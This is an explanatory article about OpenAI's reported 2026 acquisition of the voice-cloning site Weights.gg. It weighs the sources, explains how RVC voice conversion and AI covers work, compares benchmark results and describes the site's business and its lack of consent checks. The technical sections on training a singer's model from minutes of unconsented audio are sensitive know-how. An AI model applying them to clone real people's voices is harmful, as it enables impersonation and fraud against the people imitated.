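# OpenAI's 2026 purchase of the voice-cloning startup Weights.gg

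## What was reported about the sale, and what voice cloning is

Weights.gg was a San Francisco startup of about six people. Its website and apps let users clone voices, many of them famous, and share the clones with one another. Voice cloning means using software to produce speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. On 15 May 2026, Mike Isaac reported in The New York Times that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had bought Weights.gg earlier in the year. The service had by then been offline for six weeks.

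Isaac's account of the purchase relies on two people the Times did not name, who said OpenAI acquired the startup's intellectual property and hired its staff. Neither company has disclosed the price, and OpenAI did not comment when the Times asked.

Much of the interest in this small deal comes from OpenAI's history with voice cloning. In March 2024 the company showed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a voice from a 15-second recording, but withheld it from general release for fear of misuse. Weights.gg had taken nearly the opposite approach. Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg* lists Taylor Swift, Samuel L. Jackson, Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck among the voices on the platform.

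Weights.gg has no connection with Weights & Biases, whose software developers use to record how they train AI models. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, which is presumably where both names come from. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy Weights & Biases in March 2025 and completed the purchase that May, for about $1.7 billion according to press reports. Enough people confused the two companies that AI Directory, a catalogue of AI tools, published a note explaining that CoreWeave had not bought Weights.gg.

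### From the closure notice to the news of the sale

The dates that anyone can fix run as follows.

- March 2026, exact day unknown: Weights.gg announced that it would close all its services. Biometric Update gives the month, as does GMT8 Press' *OpenAI has acquired the AI voice cloning tool company weights.gg* (2026).
- 24 March: somebody started a petition on Change.org, *Demand Weights.com create a backup app and website!*, which already mentioned downtime from 31 March.
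- 31 March: the last day of service, according to AudioCleaner AI, a rival vendor that paraphrased the closure notice while advertising its own product.
- 1 April: the services and everything users had stored there were gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* (2026) gives this as the date of the company's goodbye to its community.
- 15 May: the Times published Isaac's report.
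- 16 to 18 May: other outlets picked it up.

The petition seems to be the earliest dated trace of the closure notice. It wrongly describes Weights.com as a fitness service for tracking weights and workouts, perhaps because a person or software guessed the business from its name. Weights.com was an address of the voice-cloning company. Spark by MWM's *Weights*, the listing for the company's phone app, links there for the terms of use, and the date in the petition matches the closure. The petitioner was unsure whether the notice was an April Fools' joke, and complained that the site had played such jokes on its users before.

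The purchase is missing from the list because nobody has published a date for it. A mid-May report placed it "earlier this year", a period of four and a half months that also includes the closure. The shutdown may have been part of the deal if OpenAI bought the company before the notice went up; otherwise, OpenAI bought a business that had already announced its closure. According to AudioCleaner AI's paraphrase of the notice, the platform closed because it had never made a profit. That fits either order, since a company that loses money has a reason to close or sell.

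### Who vouches for what

The closure is the best documented part of the story. Weights.gg announced it publicly, and users lost access to the service.

The two unnamed people are the source for the purchase, for what happened to the staff, and for the expectation that OpenAI will not release a similar product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Voice AI Startup Weights.gg to Its Stable* summarises them as saying that the employees now work across different parts of OpenAI.

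The Decoder reported that OpenAI is not planning a successor product, while PYMNTS and Biometric Update reported that one is unlikely. The difference is small, but "not planning" describes company policy and "unlikely" is a judgement by people who may be well informed, and neither is a promise by OpenAI not to release one.

The purchase is very probable, because two people described it to a major newspaper and OpenAI did not deny it when asked. Their accounts are weaker evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because readers cannot tell whether the two worked at OpenAI, at Weights.gg or for one of its investors. A former Weights.gg employee, for example, would know where each colleague ended up but might know little about what OpenAI's product managers planned.

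The figure of about $4 million in venture capital comes from a different source, PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. It is roughly the amount investors had put in, and is no guide to the sale price. A startup that has never made money can sell for less than its investors put in, and a buyer who badly wants the staff can pay much more.

GMT8 Press writes that OpenAI got all of Weights.gg's intellectual property, but none of the coverage lists what that consisted of. It probably included the company's own code, name and web addresses. It is less clear whether it included the catalogue of voices, because users had made and uploaded the imitations, often of people who had never agreed to be imitated. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI received those files, or whether anyone kept a copy after 1 April.

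As of December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a confirmation from OpenAI or the founders. The top items in OpenAI's *Recent news* in November 2026 covered newer products such as GPT-6.1 Terra and did not mention Weights.gg, but this is weak evidence because an item from the spring would have been far down the list by then. A confirmation could still exist in a founder's social media post or a corporate filing.

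### What later coverage added

Most of the articles that followed summarize the Times report. PYMNTS, Biometric Update, The Decoder and GMT8 Press all attribute the news of the sale to unnamed sources, and the first three credit the Times by name. They are useful for the details they pass on, but they add no evidence beyond the original report.

A few outlets went further, and the local news site Hoodline went furthest. It reported in *SF’s OpenAI Snaps Up Voice‑Clone Upstart, Erases Star‑Studded Library Overnight* (2026) that OpenAI bought the startup and then took the service and its catalogue offline itself. Hoodline offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with accounts that Weights.gg announced its own closure in March. The claim could still be true in substance if OpenAI already owned the company by then, but the date of the deal is missing. Hoodline also reported that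 the staff joined OpenAI's voice work in particular, while the Times's sources said they were spread across the company. These two versions suggest quite different reasons for the purchase.

Hoodline credits several of its claims to The Information, a technology news publication, but this is most likely a mistake. The Information does not seem to have published a report on the sale, which would have provided a second source. Other outlets attribute the same details, about the intellectual property and the engineers, to the Times. Elsewhere in the same article, Hoodline cites The Decoder for a list of imitated artists that includes Kanye West, who does not appear in The Decoder's article. Hoodline labels its piece as AI-assisted, which may have contributed to such errors.

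Reports also disagree about the order of events. IT Voice, an Indian technology site, reported that the platform closed after the acquisition, while Techstrong AI, in *OpenAI quietly acquires voice cloning startup Weights.gg*, reported that the deal came weeks after the closure. Neither gives a date for the purchase. Techstrong AI's writer may have mistaken the date of the news for the date of the deal, since the Times report appeared about six weeks after the closure. The same article attributes the view that OpenAI does not intend to launch a replacement to "industry analysts", which makes it look like an outside assessment, but the other summaries trace it to the Times's anonymous sources.

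AI Directory is right about Weights & Biases, but it has weaker evidence for linking the shutdown to legal and copyright risk. It mentions a YouTube video about the site's end and otherwise refers only to information shared publicly. Legal risk is a plausible worry for a site full of celebrity voices, but according to AudioCleaner AI's paraphrase of the notice, the site closed mainly because the company was short of money and could not afford to deal with abuse and spam.

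### The basic terms

News reports tend to use "voice cloning" for several different techniques. OpenAI's own system works differently from the one that made Weights.gg popular.

Voice cloning is the use of software to generate speech in a particular person's voice. For example, an author might record some speech at home and have software narrate the rest of an audiobook in the same voice. PYMNTS cites research led by Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London, which found that cloned voices had become indistinguishable from genuine ones.

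A voice model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that software uses to reproduce one voice. To train the model, a computer repeatedly compares its own output with recordings of the person and adjusts the numbers until the two are close. A fan can then download a model of a favourite singer and apply it to any tune, just as anyone with a font file can set any text in that font. AI Search, another catalogue of AI tools, at one point put the number of models on Weights.gg at more than 35,000.

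Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio, working out details such as the pace and where the stress falls. A car's navigation system does this when it reads out a street name, and so does the Read Aloud button in ChatGPT. Text-to-speech need not imitate anybody the listener could name, since most products come with stock voices. But the same software can both clone voices and provide stock ones. In a 2024 post that FlowingData (2024) quoted, OpenAI disclosed that Voice Engine, its voice cloner, also powered the preset voices in Read Aloud.

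Voice conversion software takes a recording and changes who seems to be speaking or singing, while keeping the words, timing and melody. Suppose someone sings "Happy Birthday" into a phone, comes in late on the second line and misses the high note. The converted recording might sound like Daffy Duck, but it will still have the late entry and the missed note. Converting the vocal of an existing song produces an AI cover, and covers were the main attraction of the Weights.gg phone app.

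Zero-shot cloning imitates a voice from a short sample, without a training run for that voice. The term comes from machine learning, where a "shot" is an example of the task. The software has already learned from many other speakers how voices vary, so it can generate speech in a new voice from a few seconds of it. For example, someone could give it a friend's voicemail greeting and have it read out a message the friend never recorded.

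Text-to-speech and voice conversion differ in whether the user provides text or a recording. Separately, a trained voice model and zero-shot cloning differ in how the software learns the voice. Voice Engine takes text and uses zero-shot cloning. The AI covers on Weights.gg were made from a recording with a trained voice model, although the site also offered text-to-speech.

The difference also affects who can control the result. As long as Voice Engine stays on OpenAI's servers, the company can refuse to clone someone's voice. A voice model is a file, and once people have downloaded it, neither the site that hosted it nor a company that buys the site can take it back.

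## How a shared voice model imitates a singer

Most of the hobbyist voice models shared on Weights.gg ran on Retrieval-based Voice Conversion, or RVC, a free voice-conversion program. Its developers, who call themselves RVC-Project, put the code on the software-sharing site GitHub in March 2023. The Ecosyste.ms listing *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI* shows more than 28,000 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, and a slogan promising a good model from ten minutes of audio or less. The licence allows anyone to reuse the code, and other programmers have built their own voice-conversion apps on it.

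### From one voice to another

An amateur can use RVC to hear their own recorded verse in a famous singer's voice. RVC first runs the recording through a neural network called a content encoder, which describes the words but leaves out whose voice it was. For each fiftieth of a second of audio, the encoder produces a list of numbers, called a "feature", that mostly reflects which speech sound is present. An "ah" should get similar numbers whether a bass or a soprano sings it.

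The usual encoder for this job is HuBERT. Its developers trained it, without transcripts, to predict labels for hidden segments of recorded speech. But its features still carry a lot of information about the speaker. *ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a benchmark in which a classifier identified speakers from HuBERT features with up to 81.4% accuracy.

ContentVec is their attempt to fix this. Before generating the labels, they used a voice converter to give every training recording the same voice. They also gave the network two copies of each clip, with the pitch and resonance altered at random, and penalised it when the features of the two copies differed. The credits in RVC-Project's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI* list ContentVec, but the encoder file that users download has "hubert" in its name. RVC probably uses ContentVec under the older label.

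The melody takes a separate route. A pitch tracker measures the fundamental frequency of the voice, which listeners hear as the note, a hundred times a second. The user can then move the whole melody up or down:

F' = F·2^(n/12)

F is the original frequency in hertz, F' is the new one, and n is the number of semitones the note moves up. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. If a man sings a low A at 110 Hz, moving it up 12 semitones gives 110 × 2^(12/12) = 220 Hz, the same note an octave higher. Moving it up seven semitones gives about 165 Hz, an E. The conversion code in *add vc module*, an update to RVC's software library, applies this formula.

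Raising the pitch by 12 semitones, or one octave, is a common choice for converting a man's recording into a woman's voice. *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* (Liu, 2024) uses that shift, and lowers the pitch by 12 semitones for the reverse. An octave shift also suits covers because it keeps the vocal in the same key as the backing track. A shift of seven semitones would change the vocal's key, so the backing track would need to change key too.

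The next step gives RVC its name. During training, the program stores the features of the target singer's recordings. During conversion, it takes each feature of the amateur's recording, finds the eight most similar ones in the store, and averages them, with closer matches counting for more. (RVC-Project's summary describes a search for the single closest match. In the code, somebody has disabled that line and put the average of eight below it.) The program then blends the average with the amateur's own feature:

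f' = αr + (1−α)f

In this formula, f is the source feature, r is the retrieved average, and α is the index rate, a user setting between 0 and 1. The settings table in RVC-Project's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion* gives a default of 0.75. A feature in the current version of RVC has 768 numbers. If one of them is 0.20 in the source and 0.60 in the retrieved average, the blend at the default setting is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50. The search has no effect when α is 0, and the retrieved average completely replaces the amateur's feature when α is 1.

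The blend helps because f still contains traces of the amateur's voice, while r comes entirely from the target's recordings. Each search has to be quick because a three-minute song needs about 9,000. RVC therefore uses faiss, a search library from Facebook's researchers, which sorts the stored features into clusters beforehand and searches only the nearest ones. This can miss the best match, but RVC's *faiss tuning TIPS* describes high accuracy as probably unnecessary here.

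*Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (2023) describes a method that converts voices mainly through a search like this. It replaces each source feature with the average of its nearest neighbours in the target's speech, then turns the result directly into sound, with no training for that voice. RVC adds a decoder trained on the particular singer.

Breaths and consonants such as "s" and "t" have no pitch, and blending them can cause audible tearing. RVC therefore brings back most of the source feature wherever the pitch tracker finds no note. At the default settings, this lowers the retrieved part of the blend from 75% to about 25%.

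Finally, the decoder turns the blended features and the pitch into audio. Its design comes from VITS, a text-to-speech system. *VITS-based Singing Voice Conversion System with DSPGAN post-processing for SVCC2023* (2023) describes a close relative of RVC with four parts. In training, a posterior encoder compresses real recordings of the singer, and the decoder learns to rebuild the sound from the compressed version. A discriminator network learns to tell rebuilt audio from real audio, and its feedback improves the decoder. A prior encoder learns to produce the same compressed version from the features and pitch alone. Conversion needs only the prior encoder and the decoder, and RVC's code deletes the posterior encoder when it loads a voice.

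The system in that paper also feeds the decoder a sine wave at the tracked pitch, so the decoder starts from a steady tone at the right note and only has to shape it into a voice. RVC's decoder for singing does the same.

RVC then adjusts the loudness of the result. By default, it brings the loudness most of the way to that of the original recording, so most of the amateur's changes in volume are kept too.

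### What the files contain

An RVC voice model normally consists of two files. The parameter file (.pth) holds the trained decoder and prior encoder, and the index file (.index) holds the features for the search.

According to the RVC developers' FAQ, the parameter file to share is a little over 60 MB, about the size of an hour of MP3 music. The training folder also contains files of several hundred megabytes for resuming training, which can cause errors if someone uses them to convert a song. The shared file can be small because it leaves out the content encoder and the pitch tracker, which work with every model and which each user downloads only once.

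Index files vary in size with the amount of training audio. One in r3gm's *rvc_zero*, an online demonstration of RVC, is 84 MB. A feature of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes, so at 50 features a second, a minute of singing comes to about 9 MB. If the file belongs to a model of the current version, it covers about nine minutes of audio. Index files are not playable audio, but they contain data derived moment by moment from the singer's recordings. They are optional, and the developers write that a model trained long enough on good recordings barely needs one.

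The developers recommend 10 to 50 minutes of audio for training, though five to ten minutes will do if the recordings are very clean and the voice is distinctive. Some users have reported success with one or two minutes, but others could not reproduce it. The developers advise against using less than a minute.

So little audio is enough because training starts from a base model whose decoder can already produce human voices and only has to adjust to a new one. RVC-Project supplies this model, which was trained on nearly 50 hours of VCTK, a public collection of English speech. According to the RVC training guide, the program prepares the recordings by cutting them at silences, splitting longer stretches into pieces of about four seconds, and extracting the pitch and features from each piece. It then goes through the whole set 20 to 30 times for noisy recordings and up to about 200 times for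 good ones. A home computer can usually do this if its graphics card has more than 4 GB of memory.

A fan can easily meet these requirements. Ten minutes of singing is three or four songs, and the singer does not have to cooperate. The model's files are small enough to send or upload, and anyone who has them can use a compatible program, such as Weights.gg's desktop app Replay, to convert recordings into the singer's voice on their own computer.

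### Making an AI cover

An AI cover starts with a finished song, in which the voice is mixed with the instruments. RVC can only convert an isolated voice, so most of the work is separating the voice from the rest of the song. For this step, a hobbyist guide on hitoha.moe uses Ultimate Vocal Remover, a free program with several separation models.

1. Split the song into a vocal track and an instrumental track. If there is a choir in the background, the guide uses a separation model made for karaoke, which takes out the lead vocal and leaves the backing singers.
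2. Remove echo and reverberation from the lead vocal.
3. Remove the remaining noise.
4. Load the cleaned vocal and the voice model into RVC, set the pitch shift, and convert.
5. Mix the new vocal with the instruments and the original backing singers.

The last step usually restores some of the reverb that step 2 removed, because a dry vocal sounds detached from the instruments. *Hex RVC*, one of several programs that combine all these steps, has a reverb control for the converted voice and separate volume controls for the lead, the backing vocals and the instruments. It can also shift the vocal and the instruments together, which keeps them in the same key when the shift is not a full octave.

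If someone puts Taylor Swift's voice on a Johnny Cash song, the phrasing is still Cash's. This makes covers easy to make because nobody has to sing, but it also means a good cover can match a singer's tone without phrasing the song the way that singer would.

### Where conversion fails

Dirty input causes many of the problems. The encoder cannot distinguish singing from other sounds in a recording. The documentation for so-vits-svc-fork, a sister program of RVC, warns that HuBERT also reacts to background noise, and the decoder then processes the noise as if it were voice. Even a good separation program leaves traces of other sounds in the song. *R2-SVC* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists reverberation, echo, accompaniment and harmony vocals among the sounds that current separation models fail to remove cleanly.

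Harmony vocals are especially hard for RVC because its pitch tracker reports one frequency at a time. When two people sing a third apart, the tracker may follow one singer or jump between them, and the decoder reproduces any jumps. Splitting off the backing vocals first, as in the cover recipe above, avoids this when the separation works.

Very high notes can also go wrong. The decoder receives both the exact frequency and a coarse version of the pitch, sorted into 255 steps between 50 and 1,100 Hz. The top of that range is just above a soprano's high C, and every higher note gets the same step. If the pitch is shifted up an octave, this affects any source note above 550 Hz. Training data is probably a bigger limitation, because the base model learned from speech, and a few minutes of one singer's songs may contain hardly any notes at the extremes of the range.

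The result sometimes sounds like a mixture of the two people. RVC's developers call this "tone leakage", and it happens because the encoder does not remove the source voice completely. The decoder is not trained to correct for this. During training, it rebuilds the target singer's voice from that singer's own features, so any remaining traces of identity belong to the target singer rather than to someone else, as they do during conversion.

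Raising the index rate reduces leakage, but the retrieved features can carry over faults from poor training recordings, and RVC-Project warns in its settings table of audible artifacts when the rate is too high. Liu describes the same trade-off for voice conversion in general: methods that remove more of the source speaker's voice also tend to remove details of the words, which makes the lyrics harder to understand.

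### How convincing the best systems are

Researchers have organised public contests in which teams convert the same recordings and a large panel of listeners rates the results. The first for singing was in 2023, and many entries resembled RVC. According to *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (2023), 12 teams used encoders of HuBERT's type, and five built directly on so-vits-svc, the hobbyist program from which so-vits-svc-fork derives. Listeners rated the best system as natural as real singing, at about 3.9 out of 5 for both. Imitating the target singer was harder, and listeners accepted the best system's output as that singer about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for genuine recordings.

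The 2025 contest instead asked teams to change how a person sings while keeping the singer's identity the same, as described in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One task was to move a phrase from one style to another, such as from plain singing to vibrato, for a singer whose voice was in the training data. The other was to do this for a singer whose voice was not in the training data, using somebody else's singing as the example of the style.

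More than 60 teams registered but only seven submitted entries, which the organisers attribute to the novelty of the task and to disappointing results at the deadline. The often-quoted figure of 33 systems includes several variants from the same teams, six baseline entries from the organisers and two sets of real recordings. None of the entries was RVC itself. In the main listening test, people recruited online gave each system 480 ratings. They rated naturalness from 1 to 5, judged whether a clip was closer to the old style or the new one, and compared it with three genuine samples of the singer.

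No system matched real singing in naturalness or style. The best scored around 3.7 for naturalness, compared with 3.9 for the real recordings, and about 70% for style, compared with 90%. Five systems did not differ significantly from the real recordings in their scores for singer identity.

This last result is weak evidence of how well systems can make AI covers. In both tasks the source recording already featured the right singer, so a system could do well on identity by preserving it. A cover has to replace one singer's voice with another's, as in the 2023 contest, where every system fell short. Listeners in 2025 also found identity hard to judge, giving even the genuine recordings only about 70%.

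The results on style are more relevant to covers, because RVC leaves style untouched. Breathy singing was the hardest to produce, with a style accuracy of 37.3%, followed by glissando, or sliding between notes, at 42.6% and vibrato at 43.9%. Violeta and colleagues suspect that these three are difficult because they change from moment to moment, while styles such as falsetto are more constant. The results support this only modestly, since falsetto, the easiest style, reached just 48.8%, and "pharyngeal" singing scored less than one percentage point above vibrato.

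The organisers also ran a second test, in which listeners compared the systems directly. The naturalness ranking hardly changed, but the style ranking changed completely. Listeners may disagree on what it means for two performances to share a style, or they may be reacting to the singer's identity instead, so small differences between the style scores mean little.

### Trained models and zero-shot systems

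A library of trained models would be largely unnecessary if zero-shot systems imitated singers equally well. Liu compared the two approaches using Seed-VC, a free zero-shot converter that Liu developed. The test converted Chinese singing into four target voices. For each voice, Liu trained an RVC model and gave Seed-VC a single recorded utterance.

| Measure | RVC, trained for each voice | Seed-VC, one clip |
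|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target (higher is better) | 0.726 | 0.741 |
| Wrong characters in the lyrics (lower is better) | 28.5% | 19.7% |
| Match with the original melody (higher is better) | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| Overall sound quality (higher is better) | 3.12 | 3.06 |

By these figures, one clip was about as good as a trained model, and the lyrics came out clearer. But all the scores came from software rather than listeners. Liu does not report how much audio the RVC models were trained on or which index rate they used, and both affect the result. The target recordings were also speech, whereas a fan would normally train a singer's model on songs.

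Zheng and colleagues did ask listeners. They developed R2-SVC by training Seed-VC further to handle difficult recordings. They added echo, reverberation and harmonies to the input, disturbed the pitch track, and trained the system to reproduce the clean original. They then compared it with Seed-VC and FreeSVC, another free converter, on a set of ordinary vocals and a "hard" set containing leftovers from separation programs. All three systems are zero-shot, so the test does not include a model trained on a particular voice, such as RVC's.

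| System and test set | Similarity, listeners | Naturalness, listeners | Similarity, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC, ordinary | 1.90 | 2.75 | 71.3% |
| Seed-VC, hard | 1.21 | 2.79 | 72.2% |
| FreeSVC, ordinary | 1.33 | 1.88 | 64.1% |
| FreeSVC, hard | 1.14 | 1.44 | 69.5% |
| R2-SVC, ordinary | 2.06 | 2.75 | 75.2% |
| R2-SVC, hard | 2.64 | 2.90 | 76.3% |

Such listener scores normally run from 1 to 5, so none of the systems imitated its targets very convincingly. On ordinary vocals, listeners rated R2-SVC no more natural than Seed-VC, and its small lead in similarity is within the margin of error. R2-SVC was clearly better in similarity on the hard set, scoring 2.64 against 1.21. Oddly, listeners also rated R2-SVC as more similar on the hard recordings than on the ordinary ones, so scores from the two sets are probably not comparable.

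The last column also casts doubt on Liu's comparison. Zheng and colleagues measured similarity with Resemblyzer, the same software that Liu used. On the hard set, Seed-VC scored only four points below R2-SVC, although listeners heard a large difference. When the team removed the part of R2-SVC that had learned from singers' voices, its Resemblyzer score on the hard set rose from 76.3% to 80.7%, while the listeners' score fell from 2.64 to 2.19. Seed-VC's lead of only 0.014 over RVC on this measure is therefore no evidence that it sounds more like the target. The difference in the lyrics is larger and easier to believe.

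The literature discussed here includes no listening test that compares a well-trained RVC model with a current zero-shot system on the same songs. The hobbyist tools have stopped changing much. Ecosyste.ms records no update to RVC's main code after November 2024, and the developers of Applio, a popular program based on RVC, have said they will mostly do maintenance because the project is "already stable and mature". Zero-shot converters have more room to improve, since their developers can train one large model for everybody. Liu trained Seed-VC on about 101,000 hours of speech, about 2,000 times as much as was used for RVC's base model.

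## How Weights.gg worked and why it closed

RVC let hobbyists make voice models, but in 2023 they still needed a place to find models made by others. Many used AI Hub, a community on the chat service Discord, until it shut down over copyright. AI Search's *Where To Find AI Voice Models for Free* then recommended four alternatives, including Weights.gg. The guide's screenshots have file names dated 20 October 2023, so Weights.gg was online by then. AI Directory's *Weights.gg shuts down* dates the launch slightly too late, at "around 2024."

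The other three options were less convenient. Hugging Face, a general site for publishing AI models, mixed voices with image generators in its search results. A site called Voice Models was a table of links to files stored elsewhere, and the third option was a Google spreadsheet. Weights.gg put a picture next to each voice, which helped when two singers shared a name, and showed how many likes and comments each model had. The only drawback mentioned in the guide was that people needed an account to download a model.

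According to the guide, all four also had most or all of AI Hub's old models. If that is right, the early Weights.gg catalogue overlapped heavily with a collection that had just lost its hosting over copyright.

### The company behind the site

One of the founders was JonLuca DeCaro, a software engineer from north-east Italy who came to Los Angeles as a student in 2014. *About*, a page on an older version of DeCaro's personal website, lists the title "co-founder", so there was at least one other founder. Before Weights, DeCaro was a founder at Alta and worked at Citadel, Pinterest, Google and Apple. The blog on the same site is mostly about taking apart other people's systems, including illegal sports streams and the code inside scam emails.

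In the newer version of the page, DeCaro describes working at OpenAI and lists Weights as the previous job. This is first-hand evidence for one part of the Times report, that a founder of Weights.gg joined OpenAI. But the page is undated and does not mention a sale, so it cannot confirm that OpenAI also bought the startup's intellectual property.

Fundbat's *JonLuca DeCaro*, an entry in an anonymous database of startups, lists DeCaro as chief executive and 2023 as the year the company was founded. The October screenshots are consistent with that year, but DeCaro's role is less certain because Fundbat does not cite sources for individual claims.

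The company's legal name was probably Paulson Court Inc., which Spark by MWM lists as the publisher of the phone app *Weights: AI Voice Covers*. AppGoblin, a service that tracks phone apps, lists an app with the same title, release month and description, but names the developer as Weights.gg. Both listings link to the same privacy policy on weights.com. Paulson Court could also be a separate firm the founders owned and used to publish apps. Court and company records about the startup may therefore be under either name.

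Weights.gg raised roughly $4 million in venture capital, according to PitchBook. That money had to pay for about six employees and the computers that ran a largely free service.

### From covers to images, video and chat

Replay, the desktop app, did the same basic job as the website but ran on the user's own computer. *Replay*, its listing on the music software site MuseHub, offers the app free for Mac and Windows and gives 2024 as its release year. The first version on MuseHub was 4.4.2, so the company had presumably been distributing the app elsewhere for some time. It is unclear whether Replay or the website came first.

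The phone app followed on 14 April 2024. Spark by MWM and AppGoblin describe an iPhone app, while ToolMage's *Weights Alternatives* also mentions an Android version. According to TheJoAI's *Weights GG*, the early features were voice models, duet covers and models for making images.

The company kept adding tools that had little to do with singing. *Weights.gg*, on the catalogue site Moge, describes video generation and chat characters that remembered past conversations and changed mood in response. SeekTool's *What is Weights.gg?* lists image editing and suggests that teachers and novelists might use the site too. PromptLoop's *What Does Weights Do?* mentions a feature called "Voyages", which the company announced while responding to user feedback, but does not explain what the feature did. ToolMage eventually listed the service under image generation.

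A company with a popular free product and no profit might well expand like this in the hope that people would pay for something else. Weights.gg could also have been following its users, who were already making pictures to go with their covers. The phone app was last updated on 12 December 2025, according to AppGoblin, less than four months before the closure.

### Making and sharing a voice

If nobody had made a model of a particular singer's voice, a Weights.gg user could train one and use it to hear that singer perform another artist's song. After creating an account, the user uploaded recordings or pasted a link to a YouTube video, as Moge describes. The training ran on the company's servers, which was a large part of the appeal, because running RVC on a home computer requires a suitable graphics card and some patience with installation. The phone app was marketed as a way to clone voices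 without a powerful PC or technical skills.

The user could then publish the model. In the phone app, each voice had a profile with a picture and buttons to play and share it. Other people could find it by searching, and likes and comments showed which models of the same singer were popular. According to AI Search, the site also displayed its top contributors, which gave people a reason to keep uploading.

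Anyone could use the voice for a cover. The phone app accepted a song from YouTube, a new recording or typed text, and it also had stock voices with names such as Anna, James and Vlad for people who did not want a celebrity's voice. Users could post the result to a feed inside the app, though the marketing encouraged them to use TikTok. People could also add a Weights bot to other online services.

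Users could also download the model and use it in another program. Some model makers therefore treated the site as storage. One of them, Voxelcraft, accidentally deleted a collection of voices from Hugging Face and left a note telling users that the old models were safe on Weights.gg.

Replay ran on the user's own computer. According to Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, users imported a song or pasted a YouTube link, chose a voice, and clicked a button to process it. Replay separated the vocal from the instruments, so users did not need the separate programs that the hobbyist recipe calls for. They could also keep just the instrumental as a karaoke track, blend several voice models into one, switch between voices during a song, or convert ordinary speech for a voiceover.

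MuseHub's listing also advertises training on the user's own graphics card, but one MuseHub reviewer wrote that version 4.4.2 had removed the training mode and stopped existing model files from working properly, and that going back to an older version fixed both problems. Another reviewer noticed that MuseHub's version was older than the one on the company's website, and a third couldn't install the app because the installation stalled after downloading the AI components. The listing's description also mistakenly directs users to the library on "Weights & Biases" to pick a voice, so the confusion between the two companies appeared even on the page that distributed Weights.gg's own app.

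### What was free and what was paid

Almost everything on Weights.gg had a free version. Free users of the website could train a limited number of models, and AI Search at one point listed the limit as one a week. According to Moge, subscribers got unlimited training, faster processing and some extra features. AppGoblin records that the phone app had in-app purchases. None of these sources gives a price.

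Subscribers paid mainly for training, which was also available without a subscription. AI Search reports that users could unlock unlimited free training by referring friends. People with a good graphics card could train models in Replay, which MuseHub advertised as having no subscriptions or hidden fees. Most visitors probably didn't need to train anything, because someone else had already made the voice they wanted.

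Each of these offers makes sense for a site that needs to grow, because users made models that attracted more users. But the company had to pay for the server time used by every model trained on the website and every cover made there. Generating video, which the company added later, usually takes far more computing power than converting a song. The heaviest users could therefore cost the company a lot while paying nothing, at least while the referral offer lasted.

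### The voices and the numbers

Most reports on the sale name the same few voices, such as Taylor Swift, Samuel L. Jackson and Donald Trump. Chowdhry's *OpenAI Reportedly Acquires Voice-Cloning Startup Weights.gg* adds Kanye West, so Hoodline may have been right about West, though it credited the wrong outlet. These names give a slightly narrow picture of the catalogue, since fans of internet personalities and cartoons were also part of the audience from early on. When AI Search demonstrated the site in 2023, it searched for "gura", presumably Gawr Gura, a streamer who appears on YouTube as an animated shark girl.

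Published figures for the size of the site vary widely.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Voice models | more than 35,000 | AI Search |
| Voices | more than 5,000 | TheJoAI |
| Monthly visits | more than 2.2 million at the peak | AudioCleaner AI |
| Monthly visits | 452,400, down 54.9% | ToolMage |
| Phone app downloads | more than 275,000 | Spark by MWM |
| Phone app downloads | about 38,000 to 76,000 | AppGoblin |
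| Members | "millions" | the phone app's own description |
| "Creators" | 5 million | Fundbat |

Some of these conflicts may not be real. The two catalogue counts are undated, so the site could have had 5,000 voices at one time and grown to 35,000 models later. The counts may also measure different things, since a popular singer can have dozens of models.

The two traffic figures are compatible if visits fell after the peak. If the 54.9% is a month-on-month fall, ToolMage's number implies about 1 million visits the month before (452,400 ÷ 0.451), less than half the peak that AudioCleaner AI reports. But ToolMage's figure could come from the weeks around the closure, when visits would have collapsed anyway, so it is poor evidence that the site was already in decline.

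The download figures are harder to reconcile, because the higher is more than three and a half times the top of the lower range. Both are probably estimates, since Apple does not publish download counts for individual apps. The number of ratings is more reliable. AppGoblin lists 757 and Spark by MWM lists 900, both with an average of about 4.1 out of 5.

The user counts are the least informative figures. Downloading a model required an account, so the millions of members must include many people who signed up, downloaded one voice and never came back. Fundbat calls members "creators," which overstates what those people did on the site.

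The users' locations are also uncertain. AudioCleaner AI describes a strong following in the United States, Russia and South Korea. Moge's traffic data puts China first with 12.8% of visits, followed by Russia with 11.2% and the United States with 5%. The two sources could refer to different periods, but by Moge's figures, most of the San Francisco company's audience was outside the United States.

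### Consent and removal

None of the published descriptions of Weights.gg mentions a rule requiring people's consent before their voices were cloned. The company had terms of service, but the articles and directory entries about the site do not quote them. The phone app's description also links to the standard licence agreement that Apple supplies for apps without their own. That agreement covers general software use and has no rules on voice cloning.

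The terms on weights.com may well have told users to upload only material they had the right to use, as most sites that host uploads do, but such a clause would have relied on users' honesty. A site can check consent by, for example, asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and comparing it with the training audio. This would have stopped nearly every celebrity model on Weights.gg, because fans could not have got a celebrity such as Taylor Swift to read the sentence. The YouTube option instead made cloning without consent easier, by letting people train a voice from recordings they did not have on their computers.

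It is also unclear whether a singer could demand the removal of a voice model, how quickly the company responded to such demands, or whether another user could then upload a new model of the same voice. The company presumably took some material down, since its team spent resources on abuse, spam and keeping the platform safe, according to AudioCleaner AI's paraphrase of the closure notice.

The number of models would have made moderation difficult under any rules. If AI Search's count is right, each of the six employees would have had nearly 6,000 of the 35,000 models to check, even if they all moderated full time. It is also hard to tell from a model file whose voice it contains, so a moderator would have to rely on the title and picture, which an uploader can change, or use the model to convert a sample and listen to the result.

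### The closure

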